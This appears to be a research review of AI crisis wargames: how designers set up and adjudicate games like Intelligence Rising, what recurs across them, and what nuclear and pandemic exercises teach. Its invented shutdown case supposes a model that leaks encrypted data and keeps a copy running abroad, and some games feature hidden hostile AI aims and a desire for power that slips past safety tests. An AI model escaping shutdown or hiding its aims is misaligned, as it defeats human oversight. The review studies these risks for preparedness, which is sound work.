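The AI's rate of growth can also decide how the game ends, even if the players make exactly the same decisions. Suppose, with invented numbers, that human defences gain 4 points every turn and that the AI takes over once its strength exceeds them. If the AI's strength starts at 1 and doubles every turn, both sides have 16 points after four turns, and the AI takes over after the fifth, with 32 points against 20. If its strength grows by half each turn instead, it has about 26 points after eight turns, against 32 for the defences, so the humans are still in control if the game ends there.

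Designers can run the exercise at two speeds of AI progress, or at least tell players which speed they chose. Experts disagree widely about the timing, so Avin and colleagues say in every closing discussion that their game assumes fast progress.

Designers must also decide how much to reveal about the AI's aims. The exercise tests how players respond to a hostile AI and, if they aren't told that the AI is hostile, whether they can find out. *Thoughts on AI Safety Megagame Design* proposes keeping the AI's current abilities secret as well, so that it can surprise the other players.

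Keeping the AI's aims secret achieves little if the AI is hostile in every game. People who join a loss-of-control exercise expect a loss of control, and may shut the AI down at the first odd sign. Designers need some games in which the suspect AI is harmless, so that players have to consider the harm a false alarm would do. The AI Futures Project does this by including good aims among those its AI player can draw.

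### Seats, resources and goals

When designers leave an actor out, they assume it will not affect the result much. *Thoughts on AI Safety Megagame Design* warns that including only the United States and China may presuppose a conflict between them, and favors having several powers whose alliances can shift. But adding actors can leave some players idle, as happened to the European Union's players in an early version of *The Endgame*.

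Players also need to know what their roles involve. Avin and colleagues noticed that many players had some idea of what a US president cares about and can do, but not of what the head of a technology company or an AI laboratory can do. This is a serious gap in a loss-of-control exercise, because the laboratory would probably make the first decisions. Organisers can recruit people who have worked in an AI laboratory, or brief players on who in the company can switch off a model.

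The public is especially hard to represent. *War Gaming Research Forum Adjudication Approaches* (Burns, Berbrick and colleagues, 2022) summarises a US Naval War College meeting of about forty wargaming specialists. One difficulty they discussed was judging how actions affect public opinion, because designers have no rules or tables for it. *Thoughts on AI Safety Megagame Design* suggests having spectators play the public and letting one player run a news service that interviews the others, so that opinion comes from people instead of a ruling. However, the designer expects many players to come from the AI safety community, and they would be an unrepresentative sample of the public.

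Avin and colleagues also advise players not to be too cautious. As a rule of thumb, about one in ten of a player's actions should be something the player thinks the real person would be only 10 per cent likely to do.

Limits on money, talent and computing power force players to choose. In a military game described in *Wargaming AGI Development*, student teams had budgets of up to $200 billion and a list of about 75 possible investments. Every team invested heavily in AI, and none wanted another aircraft carrier. The American team spent a huge amount on quantum computing and got nothing for it. The post proposes adapting the game for AI by replacing states and their military budgets with research organisations and their funding.

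Tracking resources can also reveal effects that players would otherwise miss. In the "Optimal China" game, missile strikes destroyed data centres that held much of the world's computing power. Taiwan's chip factories then became more important, because a month of their output equalled a larger share of the remaining computing power. But more detail can also lead players to choose less carefully. When the list of technologies in their game grew quickly, Avin and colleagues saw players choose at random or settle for the first option that seemed good enough.

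Winning conditions give players something to aim for, but they can create conflicts that would not otherwise exist, as in the early online game of Intelligence Rising. *Thoughts on AI Safety Megagame Design* considers giving every faction its own public winning conditions, but having everyone else lose if the AI achieves its aims. The humans would then have to hold the AI back while competing with one another. The alternative is to have no winners, which the designer finds more scientific but less satisfying to play. A compromise is to ask players at the end how well they served their role's goals, as Avin and colleagues do, which gives players a goal without a reason to start a war just to win.

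### One shutdown order, three results

An invented case shows how much depends on adjudication. Two turns ago, engineers at an AI company noticed that its newest model had sent encrypted data to an unknown address. The government now orders the company to shut the model down, and it agrees. Inspectors are in the building, and the government has a complete list of the company's data centres. But nobody has tested an emergency shutdown, and several foreign customers run the model on their own machines.

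In free adjudication, the facilitator decides what happens and announces it. One facilitator, who believes that a capable AI would have prepared for a shutdown, says that a copy is now active abroad. Another, who doubts that such a large model could have escaped unnoticed, says that it is gone but that hospitals that relied on it are in trouble. Both rulings are defensible. Turnitsa points out that free adjudication can handle situations that no rule anticipates, for example if the players ask to keep one isolated copy running for the hospitals, but warns that it takes up much of the referees' time.

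In a matrix game, a format invented by Chris Engle, the players argue first. Under the "three reasons" procedure described by the website opanalytics.ca, each side may give only its three best reasons. The government's players say that the data centres are few and known, that inspectors are on site and that the company is cooperating. The AI player answers that data has already left the building, that foreign customers have copies and that nobody has tested the shutdown. The umpire then sets the odds:

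- a 50 per cent chance that the shutdown works completely (1 to 5 on a ten-sided die)
- a 30 per cent chance that a copy survives abroad (6 to 8)
- a 20 per cent chance that the model keeps running in one of the company's own data centres (9 or 10).

The umpire rolls a 7, so a copy of the AI survives abroad. If the government's players had argued well enough to raise their chance of complete success to 70 per cent, they would have achieved it with the same roll.

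With a fixed rule, the designer decides in advance how the outcome will be determined. The government gets one point each for inspectors on site, a complete list of data centres and a tested shutdown procedure. The AI gets one point for every turn since the first warning sign. The shutdown works if the government has at least as many points as the AI. Here both have two points, so the shutdown works.

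| Method | Result | What would have changed it | What players probably learn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facilitator's judgement | Escape or success, depending on the facilitator | A facilitator with other beliefs about AI | How an expert thinks the crisis might unfold |
| Matrix game | A copy survives abroad | Better arguments or another roll | Which facts matter most, such as the customers' copies |
| Fixed rule | The shutdown works | One more turn of delay | That preparation pays and waiting is dangerous |

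Players learn a sensible lesson from the fixed rule, but only because the designer put it there. The rule also leaves out the foreign customers, because the designer did not think of them. The matrix players thought of the customers and could have suggested contacting them before issuing the order, but their umpire based the odds on a few minutes of argument. At the Naval War College meeting, Jeremy Sepinsky of the research organisation CNA acknowledged that matrix games have trouble representing the effects of cyber operations, which would make up much of an AI's escape.

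A fixed rule can work with or without dice. In Turnitsa's example of a rule without dice, a naval gun fires 100 rounds, each with a one-in-four chance of hitting, and the umpire records 25 hits. Averages suit many small events better than a single event such as a shutdown. If the AI has a 10 per cent chance of escaping, no group will see an escape under a rule that always applies the most likely result, but about one group in ten will if the rule uses dice.

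Dice make it harder to compare plans. Suppose one plan gives a shutdown a 70 per cent chance of working and another gives it 50 per cent. If one group tries each plan, both groups get the same result half the time. Only the better plan works 35 per cent of the time, and only the worse plan works the other 15 per cent. Organisers should therefore record the odds as well as the roll, because the odds the umpire sets after hearing the arguments are more informative than which group was lucky.

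At the same meeting, Pete Pellegrino told designers who concentrate on the results of adjudication rather than the players' decisions, "you've got your eye on the wrong ball." In the invented case, the government waited two turns under all three methods before giving its order, and its reasons for waiting may be the most useful part of the record. But a ruling also affects every later decision. For example, the government will turn to the hospitals if it thinks the model is gone, but will call foreign leaders if it hears of a copy abroad.

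The facilitator can influence what counts as a decision. Burns and colleagues describe an old wargame in which the Soviet team submitted an order for a pre-emptive nuclear strike as a contingency, and the strike happened without the team having the chance to give the order. One person at the meeting suspected that this procedure had produced the strike, since drafting such an order is much easier than giving it. He said the people running the game should have asked the team whether it still wanted to go ahead. The same could happen in an AI exercise if a team writes that it will cut power to every data centre once the model copies itself, so the facilitator should ask the team again when the model does.

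For a new problem, a matrix game is probably the best of the three methods, because the players' arguments bring out facts the designer missed. Once designers know which facts matter, they can write them into a rule and use that rule to compare groups. Semi-rigid adjudication is a reasonable compromise. The umpire would apply the points rule, notice that it ignores the customers' copies, and adjust the result.

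### Realism, repetition, length and teaching

More roles, detailed resources and a live AI player make an exercise more realistic, but they make it longer and harder to repeat. RAND chose short games that it could repeat. A longer game leaves time for consequences, such as one side breaking a treaty two turns after making it.

Someone who played an AI Futures game lasting more than six hours, and later a similar one lasting an hour and a half, guessed that the short game had taught about as much. This is one person's impression, but it is a good reason to try a short version first.

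Realism can also get in the way of teaching. A realistic superintelligence might hide until the third turn and then win at once, leaving the players nothing to do for the rest of the game. Beginners who face a detailed model of chip production may spend most of their time learning the rules. *Thoughts on AI Safety Megagame Design* lists data, public education and fun as its aims and says these may conflict. One solution is to build different games for different audiences, which CSER says the designers of Intelligence Rising did.

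### Pilot runs, records and the closing discussion

*Wargaming AGI Development* suggests that, before writing any rules, designers ask experts which six to eight factors matter most. Designers then need test games, which can reveal roles with nothing to do, overpowered actions and rules that always lead to the same ending. Running the same crisis with two facilitators would show how much the facilitator affects the result. Changing one assumption at a time, such as the AI's rate of growth, would show which assumptions determine the ending.

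Small changes between runs, like those Smith and colleagues made to sharpen the discussion, make sense while designers are still exploring a problem. Designers should stop making them once they want to compare runs.

To record decisions, Burns and colleagues recommend move sheets and short surveys after each move. Players write down what they intended and how they understood the other side's actions, because teams often misread or miss signals that the sender thought were obvious. For instance, a government might shut down one data centre as a warning, while the company thinks officials can't make up their minds. Collecting the sheets before announcing any results prevents players from adjusting their reasons to fit what happened. Survey questions also need care, because a list of possible responses can suggest options the players had not considered.

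Emergency planners often give their evaluators a list of the actions they expect from players. The list makes it easier to notice what nobody did, such as warning hospitals before a shutdown.

In the closing discussion, Avin and colleagues reveal what they kept hidden and ask players what surprised them. After a loss-of-control exercise, the hidden information includes the AI's aims, what it tried to do and the clues everyone missed. The person who played the AI should explain these, since nobody else knows which human mistakes helped the AI most.

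The organisers also need to turn the discussion into something people can use at work. The Australian government's National AI Centre's *Test your scenario facilitator guide* (2026), written for businesses, includes a template for recording insights and next steps. Under the guide, everyone also reads the same basic guidance on AI beforehand, so the group doesn't spend the session catching up. If time allows, the facilitator can reverse one important ruling and ask the players what they would have done next. In the invented case, the group that lost a copy abroad would spend ten minutes assuming the shutdown had worked and deciding when, if ever, to switch the model back on.

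## Which patterns recur from game to game, and why?

The outcome of a single session can depend on one ruling or one stubborn player, so designers also look for events that recur across many sessions. The main published study of this kind, by Gruetzemacher and colleagues, covers 43 games of Intelligence Rising, played over almost 200 hours. Teams regularly stole each other's AI secrets, companies raced each other, governments reacted late, and the few agreements to slow down often broke down. Some of these patterns came from the players' choices, while the rules made others almost inevitable.

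### Three facilitators' memories

Avin ran 20 of the games, Fox 19 and Gruetzemacher 15, including some they ran together. All three helped design the game and write the paper. A fourth author, Alexander Saeri, ran none of the games but organised the process for collecting the others' impressions.

The team encouraged facilitators to fill in a form after each game, describing the main events and ranking eleven themes, such as espionage, military threats and competition for researchers. Facilitators completed the form for 17 games, or 40 per cent. For about a quarter of the games, the facilitator also wrote a report for the client.

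Saeri gave each facilitator the forms from their own games. Each facilitator then separately listed answers to three questions: what policymakers need to know about AI over the next ten years, which storylines and strategies recur, and how running the game had changed their own views. In a final session, the three facilitators sorted their answers into groups on a shared online whiteboard. The answers about recurring storylines fell into twelve groups.

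The three facilitators made their lists separately, so no one of them could set the agenda. But they had been exchanging lessons for years, so their agreement is not independent confirmation. They had no form to refresh their memory of 26 games, and people probably remember a nuclear war better than a quiet ending. The paper describes most frequencies in words, such as "quite a few games", so readers cannot tell how often a treaty held or a theft succeeded. Even a count from the 17 forms would help.

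### Who played

Five of the games took place at conferences of the effective altruism movement, many of whose members worry about AI. The other 38 were for existing groups, usually of eight to twelve people. The groups included seven university courses, seven think tanks or other non-profits, four AI companies and two insurance companies.

In at least ten games, more than half the players worked in AI development or governance. In another fifteen, more than half were training to do so. Such players know what an AI company might do, but they also arrive with views about how an AI race would go. Players with technical backgrounds often focused on research breakthroughs, while those from policy or business paid more attention to regulation or markets.

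Of the 35 games played in person, 21 were in the United Kingdom and seven were in the United States. Only one, in Singapore, was outside Europe and North America. The way players portrayed the Chinese government therefore mostly reflects Western ideas about it. Gruetzemacher and colleagues noticed that many players were more comfortable in Western roles, though they doubt that confidence made anyone more accurate.

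### Stolen secrets

Theft of AI models and research methods was among the most common events. In one of the paper's examples, the Chinese government secretly hacks Alphabet to copy its research. In another, the US government and Microsoft attack a secret Tencent project to build the final system. Teams also used older methods, such as bribing a rival's employees. Victims often discovered the theft only near the end of the game, when it threatened to undo everything they had achieved.

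Theft mattered most when one bloc led in AI research and the other in cyber power, a split the facilitators found surprisingly common late in the game. The bloc behind in research could then steal what it had failed to develop. Even when a government and its companies pooled their defences, the attackers could succeed with a good roll.

The rules strongly encourage hacking, since they reward cyber power, allow secret actions and include autonomous cyber weapons. The amount of hacking is therefore weak evidence of how much would occur in a real race. The victims' neglect of defence is more informative, because they could have invested in it and many of them understood the subject well. However, each team had only two actions, and defence competed with every other use of them.

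In most games, teams also publicly condemned things they did in secret. Microsoft, for example, might sign a treaty against research that outpaced safety work and then secretly continue it. American companies deceived their own government much more often than Chinese companies did. The rules allow secret actions, but the players decided what to use them for.

### Fast companies and slow governments

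When teams published their research, the companies almost always began to race. They recruited researchers, poached them from competitors and chose projects that would attract more. They also spent a lot of time persuading both governments that AI safety was important, while assigning most of their own researchers to making AI more capable. Near the end, they rushed to finish the missing safety research or tried to get governments to pay for it.

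Governments rarely kept up. In the paper's example, global stability falls from seven to two or three by the fourth turn. While companies were trying to automate many jobs, some government players were still working on misinformation and data governance. Governments that took strong action on safety early sometimes turned to other goals later. AI became the decisive issue in a US presidential election in only a few games, and only at the end.

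The designers partly built this pattern into the game, but governments could still prevent it by acting early. Gruetzemacher and colleagues think government players often struggled to come up with inventive regulations, and see this as a reason for governments to consult outside experts in good time.

The game's design may also explain why governments react late. A real government employs thousands of people and can work on unemployment, elections and AI at the same time, whereas a team of two or three players has two actions for two fictional years. The games with the policy tree, which the study leaves out, could help separate these explanations. If governments still reacted late with a list of possible policies in front of them, a lack of ideas would not be the main cause.

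### Two blocs

The Chinese government and the Chinese company usually behaved as one team, with their players spending most of their turns planning at the same table, although the facilitator had introduced them as separate teams. The US government had to court its companies, for example by offering favourable regulation. In quite a few games, an American company agreed to develop autonomous weapons in exchange for government resources. Later, the government often partnered with the companies, which usually kept the final say over deploying the most advanced AI.

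No rule required the players to form these blocs, so their choices explain this pattern more than they explain the hacking. But the designers made these blocs the obvious arrangement by including two governments and one or more companies from each country. Adding a European government or a Korean chip maker might have made the alliances less tidy.

The facilitators also found China more predictable than the United States and at least as careful about AI safety. This contrast depends heavily on the rules, because the US team faces an election every second turn and the Chinese team faces no comparable risk. A change from a Democratic to a Republican president was usually very disruptive, and Gruetzemacher told Axios that race conditions were "very sensitive to changes of power in the United States". Some of the disruption may come from overacting, because the players decided how each new president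 behaved, and even American players found it hard to switch quickly between presidents of different parties. Designers could give China an occasional leadership crisis to see how predictable it remained.

### Broken agreements

Only a few games produced an agreement to slow down or jointly develop the final technology. In those games, at least one team with substantial research capacity usually cheated. Negotiations often began near the end of a game and failed because the players ran out of time.

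The defection check, the facilitator's secret question to each team, makes this result more likely. Suppose that each of four teams has a 20 per cent chance of cheating and that their decisions are independent. The chance that at least one cheats is

1 − 0.8⁴ ≈ 0.59.

At least one team would then cheat on most treaties, even though each team keeps its word four times out of five. The question may also suggest cheating to a team that had not considered it. Recording how many teams complied would be more useful than recording whether the treaty survived.

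Cooperation sometimes worked. Teams that paused before the final technology to check its safety often reached better endings, although the facilitators thought such caution might be less realistic. Prospects were best when teams recognised the danger early, built trust over several years and agreed on strict inspections. In almost every game, at least one team also came to advocate for AI safety. The facilitators acknowledge that this might reflect a player's personal views or a cynical attempt to gain soft power.

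### Ties, attacks and the refusal to wait

Several teams often developed the most advanced AI in the same final turn. This could happen when one team published a breakthrough, or the facilitator announced one made outside the game, and several companies then used it.

Long turns also produce ties. When each turn lasts two years, a company can tie with one that finishes twenty months later, even though a lead that long might give the first company time to test its system. A real race could be as close as the one in *AI 2027*, where the leading Chinese company is only two months behind, but the game cannot distinguish a two-month lead from a twenty-month one.

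In quite a few games, the bloc in second place attacked the leader to stop it from deploying its system. For example, China and Tencent might learn that Alphabet was close and launch a cyberattack to stop the project or steal it. A few games included nuclear strikes. Military conflict never improved the ending, because data centres were destroyed, teams lost researchers and safety work, and everyone had a reason to hurry.

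Taiwan was also important, but rarely decisive. In about a third of the most recent games, China acted against the island mainly because it needed computing power, which led to an invasion and the seizure of Taiwan's chip factories. This set American companies back significantly, but disruptions to the chip supply tended to slow AI progress without stopping it.

The second-place team has little reason to accept defeat, since the game is almost over and the rules offer no prize for second place. Players also had a more realistic motive, which was fear that the winner would use its AI to impose its values on everyone else. The facilitators came to believe that a treaty guaranteeing each state's autonomy was often necessary for a good outcome. Although they are committed to Western values, they also became more willing to accept a Chinese victory, especially with such a guarantee.

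Their most worrying finding is that immediate safety concerns never led a team to delay the final deployment, although the facilitator almost always offered that option and many players already knew about the risks. The players made this decision themselves, but the scoring affected what they could gain by waiting.

A simplified example with invented numbers shows how. A team's system is safe with probability 0.7, and one more turn of safety research would raise this to 0.9. Meanwhile, there is a probability q that a rival deploys first, with a system that is safe with probability 0.7. The team values its own safe victory at 1, a catastrophe at 0 and a rival's safe victory at v. Deploying now is worth 0.7, while waiting is worth

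0.9(1 − q) + 0.7qv.

If losing is worth nothing (v = 0), the team should wait only if q is below about 22 per cent. If a treaty protects the loser and v = 0.8, that threshold rises to about 59 per cent. Players who try to win Intelligence Rising are close to the v = 0 case. Their refusal to wait shows how dangerous an all-or-nothing contest can be, but it is weaker evidence about companies or countries that could accept second place. Some players may also have refused because they wanted to see how the story ended after four or five hours of play.

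### Do the rules describe real incentives?

The best defence of these findings is that the designers took the incentives from the real world. AI companies compete for researchers, governments steal secrets, and American presidents face elections every four years. If the rules describe such pressures fairly, the patterns show where they could lead together. This can be useful even if the ending follows from the rules, because the players may not have foreseen it. For instance, a designer might include both cyber power and research without expecting different blocs to lead in each.

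Some of the premises also have support from outside the game. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) argues that the prospect of superintelligence could cause an intense *security dilemma*, in which each state's efforts to protect itself make the other feel less safe. Uncertainty about the balance of power and fear of being overtaken could then destabilise relations between them. This is close to the facilitators' account of why second-place teams attacked. The paper's other two risks are that the United States might lose the race and that humanity might lose control of AI.

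However, researchers disagree about whether racing serves a country's interests. A RAND newsletter describes research that compares the contest for AGI to the *prisoner's dilemma*, in which two people who cannot communicate may each betray the other, although both would do better if neither did. The United States and China could each race for fear that the other will. They could also decide that the risks of racing outweigh the advantage of being first. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race* (2026) argues that self-interest could drive countries towards a moratorium on superintelligence.

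The disagreement is largely about whether each country would prefer a joint pause or racing alone while the other pauses. If each would rather race alone, both have a reason to cheat on a pause. If each prefers the joint pause, because even a country without rivals could lose control of its AI, the pause can last as long as they trust each other to keep it. Intelligence Rising has no shared victory, so its formal rewards are closer to the first case. The games can show what might happen under those rewards, but not whether real governments face them.

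Other games make the race even more explicit. At a space industry conference, eight leaders played the heads of AI companies or government bodies in a four-round game by the investment firm Lux Capital. The Aerospace Corporation, one of the hosts, describes the game as a competition to outpace China in AI, so if the players raced, they were following instructions.

Designers could test whether the scoring causes a pattern by adding a shared victory, or removing the victory for cyber power, and changing nothing else. If second-place teams still attacked and treaties still collapsed, the original scoring would be a less likely cause. Gruetzemacher and colleagues would also like other teams to develop and run their own games about the future of AI, so that everyone can compare results.

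### How other exercises compare

Other exercises already allow a rough comparison, because their organisers used different rules and often different kinds of players.

| Exercise | Finding the culprit | Information from companies | Cooperation between states | Does a pause succeed? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intelligence Rising, 43 games (Gruetzemacher and colleagues) | Secret actions can hide who is responsible | Governments fall behind companies, whose research may be secret | Difficult; the few agreements often break | Sometimes, and it often improves the ending |
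| Two *AI 2027* exercises with cautious governments | Not a main issue | Companies' safety tests missed the AI's desire for power in one game | Depended on which country proposed it | Yes with a cautious US government, no with a cautious Chinese one |
| *Robot Insurgency*, four runs (Smith and colleagues) | Determined the preferred response | The government needed network owners' information and AI companies' experts | Vital, but hard to arrange quickly | Not tested |
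| *Two Moonshots*, six runs (Predd and colleagues) | No attack to trace | Players had to judge a company's claim to have reached AGI | Players disagreed about racing China or seeking an understanding | Not tested |
| European exercises, three sessions (Shamir and colleagues) | Criminals, as the scenario specified | Governments relied on the developer's own risk assessments | Negotiations were too slow | Not tested |
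| **Overall** | **Agreement where the culprit was unknown and players had to respond** | **Broad agreement** | **Agreement that it is difficult** | **Disagreement** |

The clearest pattern across the exercises is that governments depend on companies. This dependence appears in competitive games and cabinet discussions, among American and European players, and in crises about cyberattacks as well as AGI. Girven also lists credible technical verification and ways of working with AI companies among the common themes of *Two Moonshots*. The organisers chose to put the most advanced AI in private hands, but private companies hold it in reality too. This makes the finding less sensitive to scoring or dice than most of the others.

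RAND or RAND Europe organised three of the five exercises in the table, using versions of the same method, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among three independent exercises would be. The evidence on tracing an attack is also limited, because only *Robot Insurgency* made players choose a response while several suspects remained, although teams at the Washington symposium struggled with similarly ambiguous intelligence.

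The evidence that cooperation is difficult comes from two kinds of exercise. In RAND's exercises nobody plays China, so the difficulty is what the American players expect. In Intelligence Rising and the *AI 2027* exercises, players representing rival countries negotiate with each other, and they can refuse an offer or break a promise. Finding the same difficulty in both formats strengthens the evidence, though in both, most of the people imagining or playing China's response have probably been Westerners.

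Pauses had mixed results across the exercises. The two *AI 2027* exercises in the table had opposite results, the pause in the Warsaw game about farm animals did not last, and Intelligence Rising includes both pauses that helped and agreements that teams secretly broke. These games differ in who proposed the pause, how well anyone could check compliance and how long play continued afterwards. To learn which of these matters most, designers could start every game with the same treaty and change only the country that proposes it or the quality of the inspections.

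## What do nuclear and pandemic exercises teach?

AI crisis exercises are less than ten years old, and no emergency like the ones they rehearse has yet shown whether the players got it right. Older exercises can be checked against real events. American officials have played out nuclear crises since the 1950s, and health officials have rehearsed pandemics since at least 2001. Some of these exercises took place only months before a real war or outbreak. Archives and a public inquiry also document what governments did with the results.

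### Cautious players in Berlin

In September 1961, a month after East Germany began building the Berlin Wall, American officials played a four-day game about a crisis in the city. Two teams of about four people, from the State Department, the Defense Department and the White House, made four moves under free adjudication, according to the Hoover Institution's *Berlin Crisis Game, 1961*. A second game followed at Camp David late that month. The economist Thomas Schelling, a leading theorist of nuclear deterrence, ran games of this kind.

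A veteran of the games, apparently Schelling himself, told the broadcaster WGBH that he had expected to bring players to the brink of nuclear war quite easily. The organisers of his first game planned to study events at the headquarters of the Strategic Air Command, which controlled American nuclear bombers and missiles, because they thought a war would escalate so fast that Europe would hardly matter. After many games, almost nothing had happened at that headquarters. The control team gave both sides false information to provoke them, but this rarely worked.

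He gave two reasons. Senior American officials were cautious and would not do in a game what they considered reckless in real life, and they expected the same caution from the Soviet Union. Only the first reason rests on observation, because Americans and their allies also played the Soviet side. Still, the games were consistent with what happened later, in October 1961, when American and Soviet tanks faced each other at a Berlin crossing point and both sides withdrew.

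In one of the games, American, British, French and German players tested a plan that divided a crisis into three stages, with decisions agreed in advance for each. After two and a half days, everyone concluded that the plan had mainly led them to debate which stage they had reached instead of what to do next. Anyone writing an AI playbook could run into the same problem, including the European officials who asked RAND for thresholds in an AI crisis. A threshold that anyone can observe, such as the loss of two hospitals' computer systems, would leave less to argue about than one that requires ministers to agree that they have lost control.

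Some nuclear games produced less caution than others. At RAND in the 1950s, mathematicians and social scientists designed rival simulations of the Cold War. According to *Moral Choices Without Moral Language* (2021), the mathematicians were quick to launch nuclear weapons, while the social scientists held back. Both groups worked in the same building and simulated the same conflict, so much of the difference probably came from how they designed their games.

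### A correct forecast about Vietnam

The Pentagon's Joint Staff ran a series of games called SIGMA on the growing war in Vietnam. In one, held from 6 to 9 April 1964, three teams of about 15 people tested the strategies the United States was considering, according to the Hoover Institution's *Sigma I-64 Final Report*. Players in the series included the national security adviser, McGeorge Bundy, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, Earle Wheeler, and the head of the Air Force, Curtis LeMay.

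In the 1964 games, bombing North Vietnam did not stop it from supporting the insurgents in the South. The American team then had to choose between a larger war and a retreat. The United States still began sustained bombing and landed Marines at Da Nang in March 1965, and it had more than half a million troops in the country by the end of the decade. The *Los Angeles Times* later called one of the games an accurate forecast of failure (Kempster, 1985).

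The Hoover Institution also credits the games with predicting the dates of the bombing campaign and the landing. Some of the players were helping to plan the war and knew which options were under discussion, which makes these predictions less impressive. The forecast that the strategy would fail is more valuable because it went against the hopes of the people who had proposed it.

A lack of senior attendance does little to explain why the game changed so little, since several of President Johnson's closest advisers played, though he did not. People could also interpret the result differently. LeMay wanted far heavier bombing than the administration's gradual campaign, and could take the game as proof that gradual bombing fails. Someone who disliked the ending could blame the umpires, who had relied on their own judgement. And a warning that a policy will fail does not provide a better one.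 Johnson's advisers still believed that losing South Vietnam would be a disaster, whatever the game implied about their chances of saving it.

### Proud Prophet and its reputation

Schelling also proposed the idea behind Proud Prophet, the game most often cited as having changed nuclear policy. In 1983, after a year and a half of preparation, several hundred people played it around the clock for twelve days. War Room's *Chinese Nuclear Strategy*, an article from the US Army War College, describes it in detail. The American team followed NATO's actual doctrine and a realistic version of the US nuclear war plan. Secretary of Defense Caspar Weinberger and General John Vessey, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs, secretly made the main decisions through stand-ins, because Weinberger thought players would behave differently if they knew he was involved.

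The game began with a biological attack on the West German capital, and NATO needed four days to work out who was responsible. Soviet forces then invaded. When they started to break through, Weinberger ordered the use of small nuclear artillery shells, and the Soviet team did the same. Both sides then used larger weapons. They explained their actions over a hotline, but neither believed the other. Weinberger eventually ordered the last step in NATO's doctrine, a general nuclear strike, and the game ended with half a billion dead.

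Schelling helped run both Proud Prophet and the Berlin games, yet they ended in opposite ways. Players in the Berlin games had to decide for themselves to do something drastic, whereas in Proud Prophet a war was already under way and written doctrine specified the next step whenever the previous one failed. A playbook for an AI crisis could have the same effect as that doctrine if officials follow each step without asking whether it still fits the situation.

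War Room concludes that the American players had misunderstood Soviet doctrine, because the Soviet side answered limited nuclear strikes with massive ones instead of stopping. But Americans played the Soviet side, using Soviet war plans as American experts understood them. The game therefore revealed a disagreement among Americans about the Soviet Union. This mattered because the official strategy depended on one of the two views being right. Soviet leaders, however, might have acted in a way that neither view predicted.

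The political scientist Paul Bracken, who chronicled the game, reports that Weinberger and Vessey dropped several strategic concepts afterwards, including the early use of nuclear weapons and launching missiles on warning of an attack. The evidence for this is thin. War Room relies mainly on a book by Bracken, an article by the journalist William Langewiesche, and an interview with Phillip Karber, who created the game and stood in for Weinberger. The Pentagon has declassified the after-action report, but with the findings and their practical implications blacked out.

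Other events also make it hard to isolate the game's effect. President Reagan had been briefed on the nuclear war plan, and the government had held another large nuclear exercise, Ivy League, in 1982. In the autumn of 1983 Reagan watched a television film about the destruction of a Kansas town and wrote in his diary that it had left him "greatly depressed". A historian would need to compare the views of Weinberger and Vessey before and after June 1983 to know how much Proud Prophet contributed. It is plausible, though only an inference, that Weinberger took the experience seriously after ordering all-out nuclear war in the game.

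Some officials at the time doubted that such exercises were realistic. A CIA reviewer quoted in the National Security Archive's *Ronald Reagan and Nuclear War* called a related exercise, Nine Lives, a "hodgepodge" of realistic and implausible play. In it, about 30 people tried to manage a world war, relations with many countries and a nation of 250 million. A dozen players trying to manage an AI catastrophe in two hours have a task at least as large.

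### Did an exercise nearly start a war?

In November 1983, NATO held Able Archer 83, a command-post exercise in which headquarters staff practised the messages and procedures for ordering nuclear strikes while almost no troops moved. Many historians think Soviet leaders wrongly believed the exercise was cover for a real attack and considered striking first. If they are right, the exercise itself raised the risk of nuclear war.

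The strongest support comes from a secret report that a presidential advisory board wrote in 1990 after more than 75 interviews. The board concluded that the United States might have placed its relations with the Soviet Union on a "hair trigger". The National Security Archive (2025), a research group that campaigns for declassification, has published the report and related records. According to Leonard Perroots, an American general, a Soviet air army in Central Europe went on alert and prepared for the immediate use of nuclear weapons. The board commended him for avoiding an escalation. *The 1983 War Scare Declassified and For Real* (Jones, Blanton and Harper) highlights that he acted "out of instinct, not informed guidance".

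The historian Simon Miles, in *The War Scare That Wasn't*, used Eastern Bloc archives to argue that Soviet leaders were never alarmed. East German officers knew the script in advance and reported that the nuclear part reflected the exercise's aims, not NATO's intentions. A computerised Soviet warning system cited in many accounts was still a research project, and its designers did not settle its list of 292 warning signs until 1986. The Politburo, the top Soviet decision-making body, discussed domestic matters at its first meeting after the exercise. Soviet forces ended their alert on 9 November, the day the NATO scenario moved to nuclear weapons. Miles thinks the story survives because authors keep citing one another, in a chain that leads back to one defector.

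The two sides are partly answering different questions. Miles has the better evidence about the leaders in Moscow, though he accepts that some Soviet units took extra steps. Claims that the world came within hours of war now look hard to defend. But the danger Perroots described did not depend on Soviet leaders fearing an attack. If he had recommended an American alert in response to the Soviet one, each side's precautions could have alarmed the other. A Soviet military analysis from February 1984 complained that NATO's exercises had become hard to tell apart from preparations for real aggression.

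Secrecy has prolonged the argument. The advisory board's report became public only in 2015, after a 12-year effort by the National Security Archive. In 2025 the State Department removed 15 pages about the episode from an official history it had already published.

Tabletop exercises about AI are much less likely to cause alarm, because participants only talk. But if the United States held a live drill of cutting off data centres or attacking rogue AI agents on foreign networks, China might see unusual activity on those networks and not know that it was a drill. Before Able Archer 83, the White House kept Reagan and other senior figures out of the exercise to signal that it was only a rehearsal. Organisers of a large AI drill could do the same and warn other governments beforehand.

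### Four American rehearsals for a pandemic

COVID-19 is the clearest test of how well exercises anticipate a real crisis, because many people had rehearsed a pandemic in the years before it. Researchers at Johns Hopkins University and their partners organised three of the best-known American exercises, and the US health department ran a fourth, Crimson Contagion.

| Exercise | Scenario | What resembled COVID-19 | What differed |
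|---|---|---|---|
| Dark Winter, June 2001 | Smallpox attack on three American states | Too little vaccine; disputes between Washington and the states | A deliberate attack with a known virus, for which a vaccine existed |
| Clade X, May 2018 | An extremist group releases an engineered virus | Overwhelmed hospitals; dependence on a new vaccine | No vaccine after 20 months, whereas the first COVID-19 vaccines took less than a year |
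| Crimson Contagion, January to August 2019 | A new influenza from China kills 586,000 Americans | Confusion about who was in charge; shortages of masks and ventilators | Influenza, for which officials already had drugs and a way to make vaccines |
| Event 201, October 2019 | A new coronavirus spreads from pigs in Brazil and kills 65 million people | The type of virus; damage to travel and trade; false rumours | Several times as many deaths; again no vaccine in the first year |

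The organisers were right about how institutions would struggle but less reliable about the disease. They were also too pessimistic about vaccines, the one area where technology had moved quickly. Designers of AI exercises constantly have to guess at future technology, both the AI and the defences against it.

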